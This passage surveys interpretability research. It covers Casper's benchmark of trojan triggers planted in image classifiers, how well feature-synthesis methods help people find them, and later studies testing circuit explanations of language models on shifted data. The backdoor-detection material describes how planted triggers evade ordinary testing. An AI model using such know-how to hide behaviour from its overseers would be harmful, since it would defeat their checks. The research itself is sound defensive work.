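For each patch or style, the researchers altered only one image in every 3,000. The patches and styles worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time on validation images, and the objects 31 to 43 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points, so an engineer who ran the usual test would have seen a slightly worse classifier and no sign of the bullfrog problem.

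Planted triggers test an explanation beyond its dataset because no image in a clean test set carries a smiley emoji or an elephant-skin texture. Studying the network's behaviour on that set can't reveal what these triggers do, so a tool has to help people make correct predictions about inputs they don't have. This argument applies less well to the four triggers that are ordinary objects, because forks do appear in ImageNet photographs. Someone who looked through the photographs that the network misclassified as cicadas might notice the forks.

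Casper and colleagues tested nine methods of feature synthesis, which construct images that push a network towards a chosen output. Seven came from earlier work. TABOR tries to reconstruct a planted trigger directly. Four methods are versions of feature visualisation, which searches for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. They differ in whether they target an inner neuron or the output neuron for the target class, and in whether they represent the image in a form called Fourier or one called CPPN. The adversarial patch method adjusts a patch until it fools the network wherever it appears. RFLA-Perturb also makes patches, but uses an image generator to keep them more realistic.

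The other two were new variants of RFLA-Perturb. RFLA-Gen retrains the generator to produce many different patches. SNAFUE searches for pieces of real photographs that the network represents similarly to the synthetic patches.

For each trigger, each method supplied its ten best images. The researchers recruited 1,000 people through an online work platform and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the last saw the images from all nine. For every trigger, people chose the one they thought the images showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The published scores for each trigger give these average percentages of correct answers:

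| Method | Patches | Styles | Ordinary objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
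| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No method reached 50 per cent on average, and neither did all nine combined. The two Fourier versions of feature visualisation did no better than guessing. Scores varied widely between triggers. RFLA-Perturb scored 99 per cent on the sandwich and 1 per cent on the jaguar-skin style. If the 12 triggers are treated as a random sample of those someone might plant, the standard error on its 47 per cent average is about 11 points, so the ranking of the best few methods is uncertain.

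The methods did best on the ordinary-object triggers, which do appear in the dataset, and none was generally successful with the style triggers. People may also have found the objects easier to recognise, so this doesn't show that the methods did better because the objects were in the dataset.

In a separate test, the researchers gave 16 saliency methods a large advantage by using images that already contained a planted patch. A good method should highlight the patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which Adebayo and colleagues had also compared with saliency maps in 2018.

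Casper and colleagues acknowledged that 12 triggers and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, and that real bugs may be harder to find because networks learn planted associations unusually strongly. They did not think a poor score was necessarily strong evidence against a tool. The benchmark also left out circuits, probes and language models, so it did not test the mechanistic work that Casper criticised most sharply in the blog posts.

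### Replies from defenders

A reader of Casper's posts replied that interpretability already had a rigorous test in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. Casper agreed that it was a valuable way to measure how well a hypothesis explains a network, but said it had pitfalls. Causal scrubbing addresses the complaint about intuition but not the complaint about new data.

Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, suggested in an interview with Casper that a basic science of neural networks could be valuable even if nobody used it to fix anything straight away. Casper agreed, but argued for shifting the balance toward practical work. He said that people will need working tools soon if powerful AI systems arrive soon, and that most interpretability research motivated by AI safety was already basic science. He also argued that practical tasks show whether the field is making progress, whereas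 years of exploration may not. Casper added that people had been making the same case for basic science since about 2017, without remarkable results.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends theory more strongly, comparing AI researchers who reject scientific theories to epidemiologists who say that they don't need genetics. This is a good reason not to judge every explanation by its immediate use, but explanations still need tests on new data, because a scientific theory has to hold for observations other than the ones that suggested it.

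Other replies were about particular methods. Casper had criticised researchers for checking synthesised images against real images that activate the same neuron, and asked why they didn't just use the real ones. Casper also cited an experiment in which real images helped people predict a neuron's responses better than synthesised ones did. A commenter replied that neurons sometimes respond to similar real images for different reasons, and that synthesised images can show which detail each neuron responds to. Casper accepted that synthesised images can add something, but still wanted tests based on tasks.

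Casper had also argued that mechanistic interpretability researchers should focus on automating the search for hypotheses, because human experts could not keep doing it by hand on larger networks. Another commenter thought full automation was too high a bar, and that the human work only needed to grow much more slowly than the network.

In the interview, Filan also questioned whether the trojan test was fair. If a network learns to label pictures of dogs, and a few pictures of Filan's grinning face, as "dog", the obvious way to get that label is to show it a dog. A synthesis method that produced dogs would be working properly but would miss the trojan. Casper accepted much of this, and added that methods with strong assumptions about what images look like tend to find triggers better, but those assumptions may stop them from finding very strange ones.

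Filan then asked whether trained users would have done better than the people surveyed, who were not told how the methods worked. Casper thought they would. For the fork trigger, RFLA-Gen had produced something like a pile of spaghetti in front of a striped background. Respondents tended to answer "bowl", and only 1 per cent chose the fork. Casper suspected that someone used to such images would have recognised the stripes as the tines of a fork, and thought the survey scores were probably a minimum. The only evidence was informal, from colleagues Casper had quizzed, who usually got about two out of four right.

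### The competition and after

The benchmark became a public competition. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* offered $4,000 for the new method that most improved on the 49 per cent score. It also offered $1,000 for finding each of four more triggers, all ordinary objects, which the organisers had kept secret. Contestants could use any method to find them.

In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported that an improved version of RFLA-Gen set a new record. It also found all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), as did TextCAVs, an entry that ranks written concepts by how strongly they affect the network's answer. Two other entries found three of the triggers, and one that used SNAFUE found only the spoon. Across the benchmark and competition, the organisers reported that methods now existed to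 help people find every patch and every ordinary object, but the styles remained hard to find.

The secret triggers were the closest this line of work came to a test on unseen data, because the contestants could not tune their methods to the answers. But both entries that found all four triggers compared the corrupted network with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for concepts that affected only the corrupted network, and the improved RFLA-Gen looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. An engineer who suspects an unknown bug usually has no clean copy. The entries that found three triggers did not rely on such a comparison, which suggests that contestants could find most of the triggers without one.

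In the 2024 MIT thesis *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper argued that a lack of clear and consistent standards for judging how tools compete in real use had held the field back. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* similarly objects that researchers mostly use interpretability to analyse behaviour after the fact, and that it has shown little ability to predict anything in advance.

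Questions about practical use continued after the trojan benchmark. *The Story So Far*, a later Astral Codex Ten post on the state of mechanistic interpretability, reports that one family of the field's tools generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. According to the post, researchers then gave up hope that one technique would explain everything, and the field has since begun to feel exciting again.

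## What happened when explanations were tested on shifted data?

By 2023 critics had good arguments for testing explanations on shifted data, but there were few experiments that took a working explanation and checked it on different inputs. Several groups have since run such experiments, mostly on language models. Some explanations failed and others held up, though in some cases it is still hard to say why an explanation failed or what its success proved.

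### Simplified models of bracket matching

Researchers often simplify a network before trying to explain it, for example by keeping only the main directions in which its activations vary. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Dan Friedman and colleagues tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar data still matches it on shifted data.

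Their main task was bracket matching. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then scored the models on choosing the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. The models seemed to solve this in two steps. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

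The researchers simplified the second layer in three ways. An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from that earlier position. The first method kept only a few directions of the keys and queries, and the second replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few typical values. Both used a sample of 1,000 training strings. The third used no data and put all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

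With keys and queries cut to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the full model on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model differed from it considerably. The researchers think the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the model needed for harder strings.

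The third method erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how well the model handles deep nesting. Its simplified version matched the full model on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the full model was right only about 75 per cent of the time.

The researchers repeated the test on computer code. They trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, simplified one attention head at a time, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but they found no clear drop on more deeply nested Java functions. The gap between languages was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head cut agreement on such words to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages.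 That head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

These were small models with one simplified component each, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to large language models. The researchers expected a more varied sample to close some of the gaps but doubted it would close all of them, because a feature can account for little of the variation in a network's activations and still matter for unfamiliar inputs.

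### Circuits that change with the wording

Circuits can depend on how a researcher words the prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, among other tasks. A model should follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. Automatic methods usually score every connection between a model's components by its effect on the output, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. Wu and colleagues instead found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

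The prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no connections with circuits from the other group. Templates also changed the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and a number-comparison task, and the same happened in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase the same task in so many ways. This would also make it risky to control a model by adjusting its circuits. In one case they used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

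OpenAI researchers had trained models in which most of the weights are zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. As a possible remedy, Wu and colleagues tested whether this sparsity would force a model to use one circuit for every template. Overlap between the circuits for different templates rose as the models became sparser, but on one of the two tasks it rose only about as much as the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may simply have been reusing the same parts for more purposes.

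### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap between circuits need not mean that a model works differently on different inputs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The input is five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the model should output the target next. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on their frequency in the model's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Only word frequency differed between the bands.

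They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they ran an automatic search three times, each time on freshly drawn words, which produced 75 circuits. They then scored every circuit on new prompts from its own band and from the others.

| Pythia model | Overlap of circuits from the same band | Overlap of circuits from different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own band | Circuit's accuracy on other bands |
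|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The circuits from different bands looked different, but mostly because the search was unstable. In the largest model, even two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385. If the model had used a different mechanism for rare words, a circuit found on common words should have done much worse on them, but on average circuits lost only two or three percentage points outside their own band. The smallest model's scores are low because the full model is bad at the task. The researchers also tested only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In every model except the smallest, these recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the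 full circuit and the connections common to all five.

The largest model was an exception to the average pattern. Its circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on the two more common bands, but its circuits from the common bands were only 71.7 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size. The search kept more connections for rare words, so those circuits contained most of what the common-word circuits needed, but not the other way round.

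A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so the researchers built a case in which the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token sets the rule. Depending on that token, the model had to either copy an answer from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall an answer memorised in training. Seven learned both rules, and in six of them separate experiments confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211. A circuit was 99.9 per cent accurate on its own rule and 57.7 per cent accurate on the other.

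The study shows that researchers need to run a circuit on the new inputs before concluding that the model has changed its mechanism. The near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between templates is more extreme than any between frequency bands, and a new template changes a prompt more than new words in the same template do. Their failed attempt to encourage plural verbs also suggests a real difference between templates. But overlap alone can't show how well one template's circuit would do on another's prompts, so researchers need to run that test too.

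### An agreement circuit that mostly transferred

Another study of subject-verb agreement did test a circuit on new sentence structures. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied the one-billion-parameter Pythia model using sentences that begin like "The key to the cabinet", where the verb should agree with "key". They identified candidate components using 400 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested those components on 192 other pairs.

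The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject mark whether it is plural, the head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. Yao and colleagues scored the circuit on necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. Sufficiency compares the effect on the verb of swapping only the circuit's activations between the singular and plural sentences with the effect of swapping the subject itself. A sufficiency of 100 per cent would mean that the two effects were equal.

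| Sentences | Pairs | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, as in discovery | 192 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause before the verb | 192 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause before the verb | 192 | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 32 | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 80 | 73% | 82% |

The scores hardly fell on new structures, and they rose for subject relative clauses. The Wikipedia test matters most because it used sentences that nobody had written to suit the circuit, though the researchers had to construct the other half of each pair by hand. The circuit also worked with new subjects and verbs and under most small changes to the templates. The researchers also showed that activations taken from one kind of sentence could control the verb in another.

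The circuit stopped working when the researchers added an adverb to the end of the sentence, and activations from the simplest sentences worked poorly for controlling the model on the others. These two failures limit the claim but don't overturn it. Such a small change may matter because an adverb moves the point at which the model must choose the verb, but that is a guess.

Yao and colleagues' results could be consistent with the seemingly conflicting results of Wu and colleagues, who found different circuits for different agreement templates. The two groups used different models and asked different questions. Yao and colleagues asked how much one small circuit affects the verb in each kind of sentence, and they do not present it as the complete mechanism. Another head in the model also carries some of the information. One shared pathway could have a large effect in every kind of sentence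 while the rest of the circuit varied with the wording.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether people can use an explanation to tell when a model is about to fail. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks: IOI, deciding whether a price falls in a given range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to act as if it had forgotten the Harry Potter books. For each task they prepared familiar prompts and two shifted versions, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy, such as typos, another language or a reworded template.

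Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses a mechanism identified in earlier research. In IOI, the model represents whether the answer is the first or second name. To predict whether the model will answer a new sentence correctly, the researchers take the activations that carry this information from the new sentence and insert them into the model while it reads familiar sentences that it gets right. If the model then reliably chooses the name in the same position as the new sentence's correct answer, the new sentence has probably triggered the usual mechanism, and they predict a correct answer. Otherwise, they predict a mistake.

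They compared this with the model's confidence in its own output and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Prices in dollars | Currency changed | IOI, familiar names | IOI, names in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
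| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe on the known mechanism | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both probes outperformed counterfactual simulation on familiar price questions, so someone choosing a method on held-out data alone would have picked a probe. That probe would have failed when a lira sign replaced the dollar sign. The performance of the probe on the known mechanism dropped a little less than that of the other probe.

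Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifted settings, and Huang and colleagues reported an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. Its price scores come from a version that reads the model's final answer. A simpler version that compared the first few output tokens scored only 0.624 after the currency change. The method's advantage was small where researchers know little about the mechanism. For the exam questions, they could use only the shared multiple-choice format, and on familiar questions the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor.

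In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about arithmetic. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 problems such as "44 + 22", written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model got 87.4 per cent right in digits, 36.4 in English, 17.9 in Spanish and 6.8 in Italian.

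For each model, they took the 1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for sums in digits and measured their overlap with the equivalent set for sums in words in each language. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation in Italian was 0.47, which could be chance with only 13 models. The influence of these neurons also helped predict which individual problems a model would get right. Models almost always failed problems in words on which the neurons had little influence. They did better when the neurons had a lot of influence but still often failed, so the method predicts failure better than success.

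The researchers then compared their circuit measure with other signals in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The measure needs no labels, yet it matched or beat probes trained on thousands of labelled examples. But the model's uncertainty about its next token, which also needs no labels, predicted better in Spanish and Italian and about equally well in English. The circuit measure still added some information, though anyone who only wants to spot wrong answers may do nearly as well without looking inside the model. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the measure works or when it should stop working.

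### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Familiar data sometimes cannot show which of two rules a model has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this problem deliberately in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, training 270 small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was valid. Every valid string in training was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 were at least 99 per cent accurate on held-out strings.

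The researchers then tested the models on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is nested incorrectly. Most models behaved as if they followed one of the two rules. A small group instead judged these strings by their first symbol, which they had not done on familiar strings. Held-out accuracy did not reveal these differences.

On familiar strings, some models had at least one attention head that clearly separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from the positions where they had not. These models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Li and colleagues found something similar in 79 models that they trained to turn statements into questions. Models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary (the "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait") were more likely to use grammatical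 structure on new sentences, instead of moving the first auxiliary to the front.

To test whether these heads carry out the rule, the researchers made every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly, which wipes out the pattern. Models with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule to the new strings, as expected. Models with the other, more common type got better, so heads of that type had been interfering with the rule they predicted. In the question models, disabling the heads hardly changed how the models handled new sentences.

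An explanation can predict behaviour on shifted data and still be wrong about the cause. Li and colleagues accept this but argue that prediction is worthwhile in itself, much as geneticists use correlated traits even when neither causes the other. However, their correlation comes from hundreds of small models trained on the same task, and someone studying a single large language model has no such population to compare it with.

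In the same experiment, spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on the new ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. An ablation on familiar data can therefore suggest that a component is unimportant even if the model depends on it for other data. Li and colleagues also cite a case study of SAE-based probes by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) as one recent example of interpretability methods failing to carry over to new data.

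### What a failed test can mean

An explanation that fails on shifted data may have been wrong from the start, or it may be right about the familiar inputs while the model handles the new ones with a different mechanism. The bracket simplifications that Friedman and colleagues tested look wrong from the start. The full model still worked on new patterns, but the simplified version lacked details it needed. In the task where the first token sets the rule, a copying circuit fails on the other rule because the model has switched to recalling memorised answers, but the circuit still explains copying well.

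A wrong explanation needs replacing, while a correct but limited one needs a narrower claim and perhaps a second explanation for the other inputs. Whether this limitation counts against the original researcher depends on what they claimed. "This circuit copies words from earlier in the prompt" would still be true, but "this circuit produces the model's answers" would not.

A researcher can often tell whether a model uses the same mechanism on familiar and shifted inputs by finding a circuit on each set and scoring both circuits on both sets. If both circuits work on both sets, they are probably two versions of the same mechanism, as in most of the frequency experiments. If the circuit from the shifted inputs works on both sets but the one from the familiar inputs works only on its own, the familiar-input circuit was probably incomplete. This fits the circuits for common words in the largest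 Pythia model. If each circuit works only on its own inputs, the model is probably using two mechanisms. The researcher also needs to run the search several times on the same kind of input, because differences caused by an unstable search can otherwise be mistaken for differences between inputs.

A bad score can also come from the scoring method. Faithfulness scores often divide the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect, so they can become very large when the full model's effect is tiny. Suppose that changing a subject from singular to plural shifts the full model's preference by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.76, an error of 5 per cent. If the shifts on another prompt are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is still 0.04, but the error is 400 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that tiny full-model effects account for most of the extreme scores they saw on individual prompts. On one prompt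 the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. Models are often less confident on shifted data, so this problem could make a reasonable explanation look worse than it is.

The way a circuit is scored can also hide a failure. Many studies that test a circuit leave every outgoing connection of its components switched on, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected connections. For the connections common to all five conditions, the looser method raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A circuit that passes the looser test on new data may therefore succeed because of connections outside the explanation.

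### What a passed test leaves open

A good score on shifted data, like any good score, does not rule out other explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an experiment by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained very small networks on simple logical functions and listed every explanation that met the field's usual standards. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

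The 75 copying circuits suggest that something similar happens in real language models. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three searches on the same band, but the circuits were about equally accurate on each other's test prompts. A researcher who ran the search once and tested the result on rarer or more common words could easily have found that the circuit passed, and might then have based an explanation on connections that a second search would have left out. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

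Disagreements between explanations matter when the explanations predict different behaviour on some input. The counting rule and the nesting rule, for example, give different answers on the string "())(", and only tests on more deeply nested strings showed where putting all the attention on one position differed from the real model. If two circuits contain the same copying mechanism and differ only in interchangeable connections, the difference matters little, because both support the same description of what the model does. To choose between two explanations, a researcher has to find inputs on which their predictions differ and test the model on them.

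## How did surveys and research agendas take up the demand?

By 2025, interpretability researchers had begun to include the demand for tests on new data in their research agendas, mostly as an open question. Others then proposed procedures for answering it, while teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic adopted a competing standard, judging methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

Several reviews of mechanistic interpretability came out in 2024, including one by Bereska and Gavves and another by Rai and colleagues. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, cites both and discusses what researchers should work on next as well as where the field stood.

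### Who wrote *Open Problems*

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the review together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. Its 29 authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and smaller groups. They include Stephen Casper, who had criticised the field's standards of evidence two years earlier, as well as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who both later took part in their teams' shift to practical work. The first version appeared in January 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

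The paper opens with a note that the text is a synthesis and that individual authors may not agree with all of it. This affects how to read its demands, since 29 people can agree on a problem more easily than on a rule.

### Validation as the third step

Sharkey and colleagues place validation after breaking a network into parts and describing them, as in reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. If a description fails, the researcher has to find better parts or better descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions, a complaint Räuker, Casper and their co-authors had also made in 2022.

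The test that Sharkey and colleagues propose is whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. They list six ways to find out. They do not sort these by the data each one needs, but the sorting shows how little the list says about new data:

| Way of validating an explanation | Example | Does it need new inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a component's activations, or what happens when someone disables it | Using a written description of a neuron to predict its response to other texts | Usually, but they can be of the same kind |
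| Predict unusual failures | Designing an input that fools the network | Yes, and usually shifted ones |
| Build a replacement part | Swapping handmade curve detectors into an image classifier | No |
| Compare with a known answer | Recovering an algorithm that researchers built into a toy network | No |
| Use the explanation for an engineering goal | Editing a language model and getting the expected change in behaviour | Not necessarily |
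| Beat other methods at such a goal | A fair comparison on real tasks that nobody cherry-picked | Not necessarily |

Predicting activations has become the most routine of these, because language models can do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the usual procedure for SAE features. One language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. If the score is low, the first model writes another description.

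This makes a held-out test part of the ordinary workflow, a change from reading the top ten sentences and picking a label. The test has two weaknesses. If the new text comes from the same collection as the old, the procedure can repeat the mistake that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with a BERT neuron, which seemed to be about songs as long as every sentence came from Quora. And if the procedure keeps rewriting a description until it scores well on the same texts, those texts become discovery data. Using fresh text for the final score would solve the second problem.

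Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers commonly judge a circuit on three properties, which go back to Wang and colleagues' work on indirect object identification (IOI): faithfulness, minimality (the circuit contains nothing unnecessary) and completeness (it leaves nothing important out). Researchers can measure all three on the prompts they used to find the circuit.

Two of Sharkey and colleagues' complaints about this routine concern data. They cite work by Joseph Miller and others showing that a model's performance varies widely between the inputs of a single task, so a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual prompts. They also object to what they call "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyse. This gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task,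 and they report that attempts to do so have gone less well.

### Questions without a requirement

Sharkey and colleagues are firmest about probes. A network's activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily find a pattern that happens to predict the right label. They call it essential to validate probes, including on "out-of-distribution test data that varies along task-specific dimensions". A sentiment probe, for example, might have to work on texts of different topics and lengths. They sometimes accept a probe that finds only a correlation, as long as the correlation holds on the data where someone will use the probe.

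They give no such advice for circuits or for descriptions of features. Shifted data comes up there in a long list of open questions at the end of the review, where three of the questions on validation bear on it:

- What set of stress tests would reliably expose interpretability illusions?
- How could researchers evaluate methods on their average and worst cases, and not only their best?
- How can researchers ensure that their understanding of a network's internals generalises to out-of-distribution inputs?

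Wang and colleagues had already found that the IOI circuit did well on average, when they removed heads at random, but badly when they searched for the worst removals.

In asking about out-of-distribution inputs, Sharkey and colleagues assume that an explanation should generalise. But they do not say how far inputs should shift, what score would be good enough, or whether a paper without such a test is incomplete. The journal version added a short summary of the three steps, and its examples of validation are checking a description's predictions, using the description for another task, and benchmarks.

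The purpose the review gives for interpretability implies a stronger demand. Sharkey and colleagues write that predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is difficult, and arguably impossible, without understanding its internals, because no finite set of behavioural tests covers everything a model might do. They hope researchers will one day be able to show that a model contains no mechanism for, say, explaining how to build a biological weapon. Researchers could not show this with an explanation checked only on familiar prompts.

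They also observe that different goals need different amounts of coverage. Monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may require understanding it on a narrow range of tasks, while a mathematical proof about its behaviour may require understanding it on all of them. This could serve as a rule for testing, where an explanation's purpose sets the range of data on which it has to hold. They offer it as a way of thinking about progress and do not apply it to validation.

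Later in 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a new and more ambitious goal for the field, which was to predict a model's response to unseen data. They noted that researchers often evaluate interpretability by predicting the effect of an intervention. They trained 270 small models on brackets, and their results showed how difficult the goal was, since some of the attention heads that predicted a rule turned out to interfere with it.

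### Trott's five axes

Anyone who says that a mechanism generalises has to say what it generalises to. Trott took up this problem for generalisation across models. A typical paper finds a mechanism in one network, which Trott defines by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Researchers usually want to learn about language models as a class, much as psychologists want to learn about people and not just the students in their laboratory. Psychologists can at least describe the population they sample from, but Trott argues that interpretability researchers cannot yet say what a representative sample of language models would look like.

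There is also the problem of deciding when two networks have the same mechanism. Trott borrows an approach from neuroscience, where researchers match types of cell between brains by function, wiring or gene expression, and proposes five axes along which two networks' components might correspond. Induction heads, which copy from earlier text, do well on most of them:

| Axis | What the components have in common | Do induction heads match across models? |
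|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training | Yes |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth in the network | Yes, measured relative to the number of layers |
| Relational | They connect to other components in the same way | Yes, each works with a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the network's weights or activations | Trott cites no evidence |

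The axes help because a claim can hold on one and fail on another. Trott found that previous-token heads in the Pythia models matched better across random seeds in timing than in position. Larger models developed these heads earlier and faster, and their strongest heads put more of their attention on the previous token. A claim about timing therefore generalised almost exactly across seeds, and with a predictable shift across model sizes.

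Trott measured attention on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and reports that the heads behaved very consistently across them. This is a small test on new inputs, though the stories are not very different from one another. It also measures only attention patterns, which Trott describes as necessary but not sufficient evidence for what a head does.

Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, noting that adding them to the definition of a model instance would further complicate the choice of a population. It would, but the same reasoning applies to prompts. The 15 templates in the IOI study are a sample from a population of sentences that the researchers never described. In 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues similarly criticized claims that extend beyond the tested prompts. Trott's axes give researchers better terms for stating the scope of a claim, but no procedure for checking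 it.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, offers such a procedure. The paper, from the 2026 edition of ICML, a major machine learning conference, divides the testing of a mechanistic claim into three stages:

1. Predict. The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism that could turn out to be false, and registers it before generating any test data. The researcher then tests it blind on networks that played no part in finding the mechanism.
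2. Intervene. The researcher changes the mechanism directly, by editing weights or holding internal values fixed. The experiment needs proper controls and a check on how the effect varies with the size of the change.
3. Validate. The researcher tests whether the claim holds out of distribution, using the settings from the earlier stages without retuning them.

Bugaud specifies that the last stage tests the claim itself and not just the model. A claim about a model can fail even when the model works. In Friedman and colleagues' bracket experiments, the full model kept working on new patterns, but the simplified version meant to explain it did not.

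Bugaud tried the procedure on a claim about Elman networks, which are simple networks that read a sequence one item at a time. The claim concerned dimensions of the internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 fresh networks, the blind predictions scored 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. At a cut-off registered in advance, 97.8 per cent of the method's flags were correct, and it flagged 92 per cent of the networks it should have. All 393 interventions on the proposed mechanism had the predicted effect. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

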